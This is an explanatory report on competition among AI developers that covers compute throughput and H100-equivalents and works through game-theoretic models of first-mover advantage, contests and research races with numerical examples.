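# First-mover advantage in races to build advanced AI when developers differ in production rate

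## What does it mean for one AI developer to produce faster than another, or to be first?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and the chips their models run on, and each wants to reach new capabilities before the others. People often call this competition a race. Economists studied races long before AI companies existed, mostly in the context of patents and factories. Their economic models focus on how fast each competitor produces and who goes first.

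Producing faster and being first can each mean several things. A developer can be quick at serving customers and slow at making discoveries. It can go first by announcing a plan that others must react to, or by finishing before they do. A model of one kind of speed may not apply to another, so it helps to separate the meanings before asking how valuable each one is.

### Production rate

A developer's production rate is how much it can produce per unit of time. The product may be output for customers, discoveries, or steady progress towards a known goal.

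Output is the most familiar case. AI models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word, and a developer that sells access to its model is in effect selling tokens. Its production rate depends on its marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more token, and on its capacity, which is the most tokens its chips can serve. Cost matters most while the developer has idle chips, but once they are all busy, it cannot take on another customer until it finds more chips, however cheap its tokens are.

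The rate also depends on the model and the job. In NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results, 72 GB200 chips serve 486,141 tokens a second running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The same number of chips serves 15,462 tokens a second running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a set of long documents. Some testers no longer use tokens as the unit. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, counts how many AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) a system can run at once per megawatt of power while keeping each agent fast enough for its user.

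A laboratory cannot schedule a discovery. It may find a better training method next week or never. Economists describe this uncertainty with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of h per month, the chance of a breakthrough within T months is 1 − e^(−hT), and the average wait is 1/h months. For illustration, a laboratory with a hazard rate of 0.05 has a 45% chance of a breakthrough within a year and an average wait of 20 months. Suppose a rival runs twice as many experiments, all equally promising, and so has a hazard rate of 0.10. Its chance within a year is 70%, and its average wait is 10 months. The slower laboratory may still make the breakthrough first, by luck.

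Other work is more like digging a tunnel of known length. Before a large training run, a developer decides roughly how much computation the run will use, and the run ends when the chips have done it. The speed follows from a relation that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use to work out what training costs:

computation per month = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds in a month

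Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach on real work. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation, perform about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a 30-day month. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which these chips would perform in 19 days. Doubling either the number of chips or the utilisation would halve that time. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation from 15% to 35% in the long first stage of training. Two developers with identical chips at the ends of that range would differ in speed by a factor of 2.3.

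All of this work draws on one pool of chips, which a developer has to divide. Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that having less compute, or computing power, makes it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Much of the rest went to experiments, which raise the hazard rate of discovery more than they advance any planned run. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

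### Counting chips

The main measurable proxy for a developer's production rate is its compute throughput, the amount of computation its chips can perform per unit of time. Developers use chips of very different speeds, so the chips are usually converted into H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than simply counted. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

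Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts for about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

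H100e measure theoretical speed, and they are a weaker guide to serving customers than to raw arithmetic. An agent in the middle of a long task has to keep a lot of text available, which strains a chip's memory and its links to other chips. On an index Epoch AI built for this kind of work, one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight of the older H200, according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), although its lead in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. The index is calculated, and in a check with one real model the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Across all AI chips, capacity for serving agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit throughput grew only 2.6 times, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Two developers with the same number of H100e may therefore be able to serve very different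 numbers of customers.

A developer's speed depends on the compute it uses, whether or not it owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. However, about half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

Even then, "more compute" can mean a larger stock of chips, a faster-growing stock, or a larger share of the stock devoted to research. Suppose one developer has 1 million H100e, doubles its stock each year and uses 30% of it for research. A smaller developer has 600,000 H100e, quadruples its stock each year and uses 50% for research. Each now has 300,000 H100e for research. If these growth rates and research shares hold, the smaller developer pulls ahead in research compute immediately and in total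 stock after about nine months.

The share of compute that a developer gives to research can change from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research more than half in 2024. Growth figures also differ in what they measure, because some describe the total stock of computing power and others describe new purchases. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025.

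### Endowed speed and chosen speed

A developer that enters a race with more chips than its rivals starts with an advantage in speed. It can also choose to go faster with the resources it has, for example by skipping safety work.

Suppose two developers with identical chips finish training similar models on the same day. Both had planned three months of safety work before release: testing for dangerous abilities, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and fixing what they find. One cuts this work to one month and releases its model two months before the other, with no increase in compute throughput. Cutting the work also makes it more likely to release a model that does harm, and part of that harm may fall on people outside the company.

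The distinction between chosen and endowed speed matters because a rival can match a cut in testing within days but needs far longer to match a data centre. A model of a race treats endowed speed as part of the starting position and chosen speed as one of the moves.

Whether something counts as a developer's endowment or its choice depends on the time period. A developer can do little about its stock of chips this month, but over a few years it can choose how many to acquire. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Skill in using chips is partly endowment, because a developer already has some methods, and partly choice, because it decides how much effort to put into finding better ones. Epoch AI describes developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute who try to make up the difference by inventing methods that need less compute,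 copying the leaders' ideas, and using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

### Starting ahead, moving first and arriving first

Suppose three firms each want to build a model that can keep a company's accounts without supervision, which takes 12 units of training computation. When the comparison begins in January, Firm A has already done 4 units and adds 0.5 a month. Firm B has done none and adds 0.8 a month. In February, Firm B signs a public, non-cancellable contract for a data centre that will open in two years, and the other two firms revise their building plans in response. Firm C also starts from zero but adds 1.2 units a month. Firm C has its model after 10 months, Firm B after 15 and Firm A after 16.

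Firm A had a head start, which is time or progress a developer already has when the comparison begins. Firm B moved first by making a choice that its rivals saw and had to respond to. Firm C arrived first by reaching the capability before the others, though Firm B could still be the first to sell a model if Firm C kept its own private for six months. How much time a lead in progress represents depends on the developer's production rate. Firm A's 4 units are eight months of its own work but a little over three months of Firm C's.

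Business writers mostly use "first mover" for the first company to enter a market, meaning the one that arrives first. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the first mover is whoever chooses first. First-mover advantage, the extra payoff from being first, can therefore refer to Firm B's position or to Firm C's, and evidence that one of them has an advantage does not show that the other does.

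### What each side can see

In game theory, a developer moves first if its rival sees its choice before making its own. Suppose one developer settles its chip order in January and keeps it secret, and a rival settles its own in March. The game is simultaneous, because each chose without seeing the other's choice. If the January order had been public, the game would have been sequential, even with the same decisions on the same dates.

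A small example shows why this matters. Two developers each decide whether to build a large or a small data centre. If both build large, they flood the market and neither makes any money. The payoffs, in arbitrary units of profit, are these:

| | B builds large | B builds small |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds large** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 2 |
| **A builds small** | A gets 2, B gets 5 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

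A best reply is the choice that gives a developer its highest payoff, given what the other one does. If B builds small, A's best reply is to build large and get 5 instead of 4. If B builds large, A's best reply is to build small and get 2 instead of 0. An equilibrium is a set of choices that are best replies to each other, so no developer gains by changing its choice alone. This game has two equilibria without randomness, one in which A builds large and B builds small, and one in which they do the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each developer builds large with probability one third. Both building small would give the highest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium, because either developer would gain by switching to large.

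When the developers choose simultaneously, the table doesn't determine which of them gets the 5, but when they choose in turn, the order of moves does. If A chooses first, it can work out that B will build small if A builds large, and large if A builds small, so A builds large and gets the 5.

That reasoning assumes that A cannot back out. If A only announces a large data centre and could still cancel it, B can ignore the announcement and build large itself, and A's best reply is then to cancel. To gain from going first, A needs a commitment, meaning a choice that is hard to reverse and that rivals can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of Cortez, who burned his ships on landing in Mexico, which left his soldiers unable to retreat, and made sure the Aztecs saw the fire. A data centre is a weaker commitment because its owner can rent it out. Elon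 Musk's company xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre for its own models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a competitor.

AI developers also have only imprecise information about one another's choices. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, Epoch AI notes, while press reports of the two companies' cloud bills for the year put the ratio at about 42%. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that in equilibria without randomness, the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even slight noise in what the second mover observes. In such an equilibrium the second mover is already sure what the first will do, so it attributes any surprising signal to error and does not react. The first mover's actual choice then has no more influence than if it were unseen.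 In the example, if B is convinced that A will build small, it can dismiss reports of a huge building site and build large itself.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of varying quality. The choices of experienced players did not support his prediction. In practice, moving first may keep some of its value even when a rival sees the first mover's plans imperfectly.

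## Does the faster producer gain more from moving first?

Whether the faster producer gains more from moving first depends on why the other firm is slower. A slow producer may pay more for each unit, run out of capacity, or get less research out of each dollar. If the slow firm has higher costs, the fast firm gains more money from moving first, though both gain the same percentage. If the slow firm has run out of capacity, moving first can be worth nothing to either firm. In a two-firm contest for a single prize, the fast firm does best by moving second, although a third competitor can reverse that.

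The worked cases below compare three orders of play: both firms choose simultaneously, the fast firm chooses first, or the slow firm chooses first. The leader is the firm that moves first, whether or not it has the better model, and the follower is the firm that responds. According to *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), a leader never does worse than in simultaneous play if the follower always has a single best reply. The leader can repeat the choice it would have made in simultaneous play, and the follower then has no reason to change its own. The follower may end up better or worse off than in simultaneous play.

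### When the slower firm has higher costs

Suppose two developers sell access to models that customers consider interchangeable. Each developer decides how much to produce, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. A unit costs the fast developer 10 and the slow one 22. Economists call this game Cournot competition if both choose their output at the same time and Stackelberg competition if one chooses first, after the economists who described the two versions in 1838 and 1934.

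Write F for the fast firm's output and S for the slow firm's. The fast firm earns the price minus its cost on each unit, so its profit is

(100 − F − S − 10) × F = (90 − F − S) × F

For a given S, the fast firm's profit is highest when F = (90 − S)/2. By the same reasoning, the slow firm's best reply is S = (78 − F)/2. If the firms move simultaneously, each output must be the best reply to the other, which is true only when F = 34 and S = 22. The price is then 44. The fast firm earns 34 on each of its 34 units, a profit of 1,156, and the slow firm earns 22 on each of its 22 units, a profit of 484.

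Now let the fast firm choose first. It knows that the slow firm will respond with (78 − F)/2, so it can put that in place of S:

(90 − F − (78 − F)/2) × F = (51 − F/2) × F

If the fast firm leads, its profit is highest when it produces 51, and the slow firm then produces 13.5. If the slow firm leads and produces S, its profit is (33 − S/2) × S. This is highest at S = 33, and the fast firm responds by producing 28.5.

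| | Fast firm's output | Slow firm's output | Price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 34 | 22 | 44 | 1,156 | 484 |
| Fast firm leads | 51 | 13.5 | 35.5 | 1,300.5 | 182.25 |
| Slow firm leads | 28.5 | 33 | 38.5 | 812.25 | 544.5 |

Moving first is profitable because the follower cuts its own output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces, so the price falls by only half as much as it otherwise would. As in the data-centre example, the leader needs a real commitment to its output, because once the slow firm has settled on 13.5 units, the fast firm would earn more (about 1,463) by cutting back from 51 to 38.25.

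Compared with simultaneous play, moving first adds 144.5 to the fast firm's profit and 60.5 to the slow firm's, an increase of exactly one-eighth for each. The formulas in van Damme and Hurkens's *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996) give the same ratio for any two unit costs, as long as demand is linear and neither firm drops out of the market. When costs are equal, as in the comparison in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the leader's profit also rises by one-eighth, while the follower's falls by seven-sixteenths.

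The advantage of moving first can also be measured as an equivalent gain in speed. To earn as much in simultaneous play as it does by leading, the fast firm would have to lower its unit cost from 10 to about 6.9, and the slow firm from 22 to about 20.

The slow firm loses more by following, at least in proportion to its profit. It earns 62% less when the fast firm leads than when both move simultaneously, while the fast firm earns 30% less when the slow firm leads. Leading instead of following roughly triples the slow firm's profit and raises the fast firm's by 60%.

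The order of moves can determine which firm sells more. In simultaneous play the fast firm sells about one and a half times as much as the slow one, but when the slow firm leads, it sells 33 units to the fast firm's 28.5. If the slow firm's unit cost is c, it produces 55 − c as leader and the fast firm responds with 17.5 + c/2, so the slow firm sells more when c is below 25. It also earns more only when c is below about 17.7, so between 17.7 and 25 it has the larger market share but the smaller profit.

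If the cost gap is large enough, a fast leader takes the whole market. The slow firm can survive simultaneous play at any cost below 55, but if the fast firm leads, it survives only at a cost below 40. At a cost of 45, for instance, the slow firm would sell 6.7 units in simultaneous play. A fast leader would produce 55 units, which pushes the price down to 45, so the slow firm can't profit from selling. The fast firm's profit is 1,925 when it leads, compared with 1,736 in simultaneous play.

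These calculations assume that both firms know the level of demand. If the leader has private information about demand, the follower can infer it from the leader's output. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) models a leader that produces less than it otherwise would to make demand look weak. The follower works out the true demand anyway, and over a wide range of conditions it earns more than the leader. A developer that orders an enormous data centre may have a similar problem, because rivals can infer from the order how much demand it expects.

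### When the slower firm runs out of capacity

A slow developer may have the same cost per customer as its rival but too few chips. Suppose both firms have a unit cost of 10, and the slow firm cannot make more than 25 units. If the firms move simultaneously, each would produce 30 units and earn 900 without the cap. With the cap, the slow firm produces its maximum of 25, and the fast firm's best reply is (90 − 25)/2 = 32.5. The price is 42.5, and the fast firm earns 1,056.25 while the slow firm earns 812.5.

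Letting one firm go first changes nothing. A slow leader would like to produce 45 units but can produce only 25. A fast leader gains nothing by producing a little more than 32.5, because the slow firm goes on producing 25. The slow firm starts to cut back only when the fast firm's output passes 40, and by then the price has fallen a long way. Beyond that point, the fast firm earns the most by producing 45 units, but the 1,012.5 it earns there is less than it would earn by staying at 32.5.

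A looser cap on the slow firm gives the fast firm a reason to lead. Suppose the cap is k units, with k below 30. If the fast firm lets the slow one produce at its cap, it earns ((90 − k)/2)². If it instead produces 45 units, which pushes the slow firm down to 22.5, it earns 1,012.5 whatever the cap is. The second profit is higher when k is above about 26.4, so the fast firm gains from leading when the cap is between 26.4 and 30. The slow firm doesn't, because it already produces at its cap in simultaneous play. With a cap above 30, the slow firm has spare capacity and starts to gain from leading too, but it needs a capacity of 45 to get the full benefit.

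| Slow firm's cap | Fast firm's profit in simultaneous play | Fast firm's gain from leading | Slow firm's gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,056.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | 961 | 51.5 | 0 |
| 36 | 900 | 112.5 | 72 |
| 45 or more | 900 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

With a cap of 28, the fast firm has to increase its output a lot to benefit from leading. Its profit falls from 961 to 952 as its output rises from 31 to 34, then climbs towards 1,012.5 as output rises further. A fast firm that tried only a small increase would wrongly conclude that leading doesn't raise profit.

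A limit on the slow firm's output can be worth more to the fast firm than moving first. When both firms move at the same time, capping the slow firm's output at 25 raises the fast firm's profit by 156.25. Moving first against an uncapped rival raises it by only 112.5.

In practice, a slower developer may well have both a higher unit cost and a cap on output. If the slow firm's unit cost is 22, it would like to produce 22 units when both firms move simultaneously. Moving first becomes worthless to the fast firm only when the cap is below about 17.9 units. That is about 19% less than the slow firm would like to produce, compared with 12% less when the two firms' costs are equal. A follower with higher costs cuts back further when the leader expands, which gives the leader more reason to expand.

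Once the slow firm has time to acquire more chips, the competition looks more like the first case, with data centres in place of units sold.

### When both firms compete for one prize

In a contest, unlike a market where both firms sell something, only one firm wins the prize. Each firm's effort raises its chance of winning, and the loser's effort is wasted. The prize might be a breakthrough that only the first firm to find it can exploit, or a government contract awarded to one firm.

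Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each firm. The fast firm spends x on effort and the slow firm spends y, and each unit of the fast firm's effort counts 1.5 times. The fast firm's chance of winning is then

1.5x / (1.5x + y)

Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, describes one way to interpret a formula like this, in which firms use effort to get random draws and the firm with the best draw wins. If the draws are experiments, the fast firm can run three with the effort the slow firm needs for two. The model has only one round, so it leaves out how a research race unfolds over time.

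In simultaneous play, each firm raises its effort until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected winnings. That gives two conditions:

150y / (1.5x + y)² = 1 for the fast firm

150x / (1.5x + y)² = 1 for the slow firm

Both can hold only if x and y are equal, which makes each firm's effort 24. The fast firm wins 60% of the time, so its expected payoff is 60 − 24 = 36. The slow firm's is 40 − 24 = 16.

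When the fast firm leads, the slow firm's best reply is y = √(150x) − 1.5x. The fast firm's payoff is then √(150x) − x, which is highest at x = 37.5. When the slow firm leads, the fast firm's best reply is x = (√(150y) − y)/1.5. The slow firm's payoff is then 100√(y/150) − y, which is highest at y = 16.7.

| | Fast firm's effort | Slow firm's effort | Fast firm's chance | Fast firm's payoff | Slow firm's payoff |
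|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 24 | 24 | 60% | 36 | 16 |
| Fast firm leads | 37.5 | 18.75 | 75% | 37.5 | 6.25 |
| Slow firm leads | 22.2 | 16.7 | 67% | 44.4 | 16.7 |

The fast firm prefers to follow, because following raises its payoff by 8.4 and leading raises it by only 1.5. Leading increases its chance of winning by 15 percentage points, which adds 15 to its payoff, but the extra effort takes away 13.5. When it follows, its chance of winning rises by only about 7 points, but it also puts in slightly less effort.

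This happens because the two firms respond to each other in opposite ways. Starting from the simultaneous outcome, if the fast firm adds one unit of effort, the slow firm is discouraged and cuts its effort by about a quarter of a unit. If the slow firm adds one unit, the race becomes closer and the fast firm responds by adding about a sixth of a unit. So a fast firm that moves first raises its effort to discourage its rival, while a slow firm that moves first lowers its effort to avoid provoking the fast firm, which can then lower its own.

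Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that in general a favourite, which has a better than even chance of winning in simultaneous play, puts in more effort when it commits first than when both sides move at once, while an underdog that commits first puts in less. Baik and Shogren (2008), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a reprint of a 1992 comment on Dixit's paper, pointed out that total effort therefore rises when the favourite moves first and falls when the underdog does. In the example, total effort is 48 in simultaneous play, 56.25 when the fast firm moves first and 38.9 when the slow firm does. According to *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), Leininger found in 1993 that total spending falls below its simultaneous level when the weaker player moves first.

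Both firms would rather lead than play simultaneously, but they rank leading and following differently. According to *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005), the favourite prefers moving second to moving first, and the underdog prefers the reverse.

The gain from moving first depends on the size of the speed advantage. If the fast firm's effort counts m times, with m between 1 and 2, whichever firm leads earns (1 + m)²/(4m) times what it would earn if both moved at once. At m = 1.5 that is a gain of about 4%. At m = 1 the gain is zero, which fits a more general result. *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) proves that committing first gains nothing in a wide class of contests between two equals. At m = 2, a fast leader spends 50 and the slow firm gives up. The fast firm would still do better to follow, because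 it earns 50 by driving its rival out and 56.25 by letting the slow firm commit first.

Shogren and Baik (1992) tested part of this theory experimentally in *Favorites and Underdogs*. Favourites who moved first put in more effort than predicted for simultaneous moves, and underdogs often chose their best reply. Total spending was also significantly higher than predicted for simultaneous moves. Shogren and Baik described the behaviour as partially consistent with the theory.

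Kirkegaard found that Dixit's pattern holds in many kinds of contest, as long as the competitors use the same kind of technology and differ only in how efficiently they can use it. The pattern can fail when they use different kinds of technology, for example if one laboratory pursues unlikely breakthroughs and the other makes steady improvements. A favourite may then reduce its effort when the underdog tries harder.

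This result can also fail to hold if effort reduces the value of the prize. In *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) found that the favourite in such contests can end up moving first, and that even when two competitors are equal, either can gain from committing first. This might apply to AI developers if racing leads them to release unsafe models and the resulting accidents put customers off every developer's products.

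### Why the cases differ

Esther Gal-Or gave the standard explanation in the 1985 paper *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages*. Whether a firm does better by leading or following depends on the slope of the firms' best replies, meaning whether a firm does more or less when its rival does more.

To see why, start from the simultaneous outcome and let the leader change its output or effort slightly. The direct effect on its own profit is about zero, because it was already choosing its best reply. Any gain has to come through the follower's response:

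effect on the leader's profit ≈ effect of the follower's action on the leader × slope of the follower's best reply

In all three cases, a firm loses when its rival produces more or tries harder, so the first term is negative. If the slope is negative too, the leader gains by doing more, which hurts the follower. If the slope is positive, the leader gains by doing less, which helps the follower. The slopes at the simultaneous outcomes are:

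| | Slow firm's response to one more unit from the fast firm | Fast firm's response to one more unit from the slow firm |
|---|---|---|
| Higher costs | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Cap of 25 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Contest | −1/4 | +1/6 |

According to the lecture slides *Oligopoly Theory*, a leader does strictly better than in simultaneous play whenever the slope of its rival's best reply is not zero. That assumes the leader can change its output freely. In the capped case, the fast firm would cut back if the slow firm produced more, but the slow firm is already producing all it can. The slope of the slow firm's best reply is zero, so the fast firm cannot gain from a small change in output. With a cap of 28, that slope is still zero at the simultaneous outcome, and the fast firm gains only by changing its output enough to make the slow firm respond.

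Gal-Or showed that, when firms are identical, the leader earns more than the follower if their best replies slope down and less if they slope up. In the contest, one firm's best reply slopes down and the other's slopes up, so the slow firm wants to lead and the fast firm wants to follow. These preferences are compatible, but they conflict when the slow firm has higher costs, because both firms then want to lead.

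When firms compete on price, their best responses usually slope upward, because a rival's price increase lets a firm raise its own price. Suppose two identical firms have no costs, and each sells 100 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 33.3 and earn 2,222. If one moves first, it charges 35.7 and earns 2,232, while the follower charges 33.9 and earns 2,302. Both earn more than in simultaneous play, but the follower gains more. A developer could therefore want to commit to a data centre before its rival does, but wait for the rival to publish its prices first.

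Von Stengel (2010) proved in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* that, in a broad class of games between two identical firms, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both moved simultaneously. The follower earns more than the leader in the pricing example, and less than it would in simultaneous play when equal firms compete on output.

### More rivals, several fronts and hidden choices

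The fast firm prefers to follow only when it is the clear favourite, which is less likely when it has several rivals. Dixit found that in a contest with many players, if nobody has a better than even chance of winning, any player that moves first will commit extra effort. The others each expect to lose more often than not, so they respond by reducing their own effort. With three equal contestants and a prize of 100, simultaneous play gives each a payoff of 11.1. If one commits first and the other two respond simultaneously, the leader gets 12.5 and the others get 6.25 each.

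Adding a second slow rival to the example above also reverses the fast firm's preference, so it now does best by leading. The fast firm's effort still counts 1.5 times as much as a slow firm's. In simultaneous play, it wins half the time and gets 25. If one slow firm commits first, the fast firm's payoff falls to 21.8, because the slow leader now raises its effort instead of lowering it. If both slow firms commit first, the fast firm gets 25 again. If the fast firm commits first, it spends 66.7, both slow firms give up, and it gets 33.3.

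*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) proves that among equal competitors, each player puts in more effort and earns more than those who move later. Earlier players can discourage more rivals because more rivals see what they do.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) analyses two competitors that each divide a fixed budget among several fronts, as a developer does when it splits its chips between products. A leader with a much larger budget than its rival gains only marginally from moving first. A leader with a much smaller budget can multiply its payoff, with no upper limit on the ratio. The extreme case arises when there are two fronts and the richer side places almost no value on one that the poorer side values highly. Here too, the weaker side has more to gain from going first in proportion to its payoff, though the absolute gain may be small.

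All these advantages require the follower to see what the leader has done, and in a contest even a small obstacle to seeing it can remove them. Morgan and Várdy assumed that the follower must pay at least a small amount to observe the leader's effort. As in Bagwell's result on noisy signals, the follower is already sure what the leader will do, so it has no reason to pay, and both firms choose as they would if they moved at the same time. In the two-firm example, the payoffs return to 36 and 16 whoever goes first.

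Moving first keeps its full value if the follower can pay a low enough cost to see the leader's results, rather than its effort. Results depend partly on luck, so the follower cannot deduce them in advance and has a reason to look. For AI developers, effort corresponds roughly to a research budget, which rivals have to estimate, and results to a released model, which they can test.

A favourite may gain from leading through effort alone if the follower can choose how closely to observe that effort. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower can buy a more or less accurate signal of the leader's effort, instead of choosing between a perfect view and none. A favourite that leads can then choose its effort partly at random, which gives its rival a reason to buy information. The favourite earns more than it would if the follower could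 see its effort perfectly and for free.

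## How large a head start makes up for a slower rate?

In a research race that lasts months or years, a slower firm can still win if it starts early enough. How early it must start depends on whether past work brings a firm closer to finishing and whether a firm that sees itself falling behind keeps going.

### A fixed amount of work

The simplest case is a project whose size everyone knows, such as a training run with a set amount of computation. The fast firm needs 24 months. The slow firm works at 0.8 of its rate and needs 24/0.8 = 30 months, so a six-month head start produces a tie. If the fast firm needs T months and the slow firm works at a fraction s of its rate, the head start that ties them is

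T × (1/s − 1)

The head start the slow firm needs grows with the length of the project. At 0.8 of the fast firm's rate, it needs three months if the project takes the fast firm one year, and twelve months if it takes the fast firm four years. At half the rate, it needs a head start as long as the fast firm's entire project.

The slow firm's lead shrinks throughout the race. It is six months when the fast firm starts, three months a year later, and zero at the finish. An early lead is a poor guide to the winner unless one also knows the two rates and how much work remains.

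Often nobody knows how much work a new capability will take. If the amount is the same for both firms, the slow firm wins with its six-month head start whenever the project takes less than 24 months of the fast firm's work. If the amount averages 24 months and follows an exponential distribution, in which short projects are more common than long ones, the slow firm wins 63% of the time, and a head start of 4.2 months is enough for even odds.

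### Discovery without memory

Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980) modelled research in which each firm has a constant hazard rate. In Loury's model a firm pays for all its research at the start, while in Lee and Wilde's it pays as it goes until someone succeeds. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) sets out both models. If the firms start together, each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined hazard rate. With monthly hazard rates of 0.03 and 0.06, the slower firm has a one-in-three chance of winning.

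Now give the slow firm a head start of H months. The chance that it finds nothing in that time is e^(−0.03H), and if it finds nothing, it goes on to lose two times in three. Its chance of winning is therefore

1 − (2/3) × e^(−0.03H)

A six-month head start raises the slower firm's chance of winning from 33% to about 44%, and a head start of about 9.6 months gives it even odds. It would need about 23 months for even odds against a rival that would succeed as soon as it started, because that is how long the slower firm needs to have a 50% chance of succeeding alone.

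All of the benefit comes from the chance of finishing before the rival starts. If the six months pass without a discovery, the slow firm's chance falls back to one in three, as if it had never had a head start. It is like waiting to roll a six: whoever starts rolling earlier may get one before the other player sits down, but failed rolls don't make the next one any luckier. Vickers shows this with the exponential formula. If u units of knowledge were not enough for a discovery, the chance that z more will not be enough either is

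e^(−(u + z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z)

which does not depend on u. On a project of known size, by contrast, each month of work leaves less to do.

Economists have long been uneasy about this property. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) argues that a competition with this property is not a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers* (Leung and Kwok) calls the property undesirable but keeps it because it makes the mathematics manageable.

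Much research lies between these two cases. A project may have several stages, each requiring a discovery before the next can begin. With the average times still at 24 and 30 months, the table below shows the head start that gives the slow firm even odds.

| Project | Head start for even odds |
|---|---|
| One random discovery | 3.2 months |
| Two stages | 4.5 months |
| Four stages | 5.3 months |
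| Fixed amount of work | 6.0 months |

With more stages, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, and the race comes to resemble one with a fixed amount of work. A slow firm therefore needs a smaller head start when the outcome depends heavily on luck, but a large head start also gives it less certainty of winning.

These calculations assume that neither firm changes its rate, but competition can affect how fast firms work. Vickers shows that when more identical firms enter the race, each one works more slowly in Loury's model and faster in Lee and Wilde's.

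### When the follower gives up

A firm that can see its rival's progress may decide to quit the race. Fudenberg and his colleagues study two equally efficient firms whose chance of success at any moment rises with experience. The prize is large enough to reward one firm's research, but if both firms continue until one succeeds, both expect to lose money. Fudenberg and his colleagues prove that if one firm starts earlier, the other gives up immediately, however small the head start.

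The proof works backwards from later in the race. Research is unprofitable until a firm has enough experience. If both firms stay in, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on the leader will not quit, so the follower, which still expects a loss, must. A follower that foresees this has no reason to pay for research now. It gives up even if its chance of winning would be almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favourite. If the prize were large enough for both firms to expect a profit, neither would quit.

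The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog, or overtake the leader before the race ends. In a race with two stages, for example, the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader, who may then quit instead. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower gives up at the start, tries for a limited time, or continues at least until someone completes the first stage.

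Leapfrogging is also possible when firms learn about each other's progress after a delay. In another version of the model, each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Taking two steps in a period costs more than twice as much as taking one. A follower that is two or more steps behind quits. When the firms are level and near the finish, both take two steps at a time.

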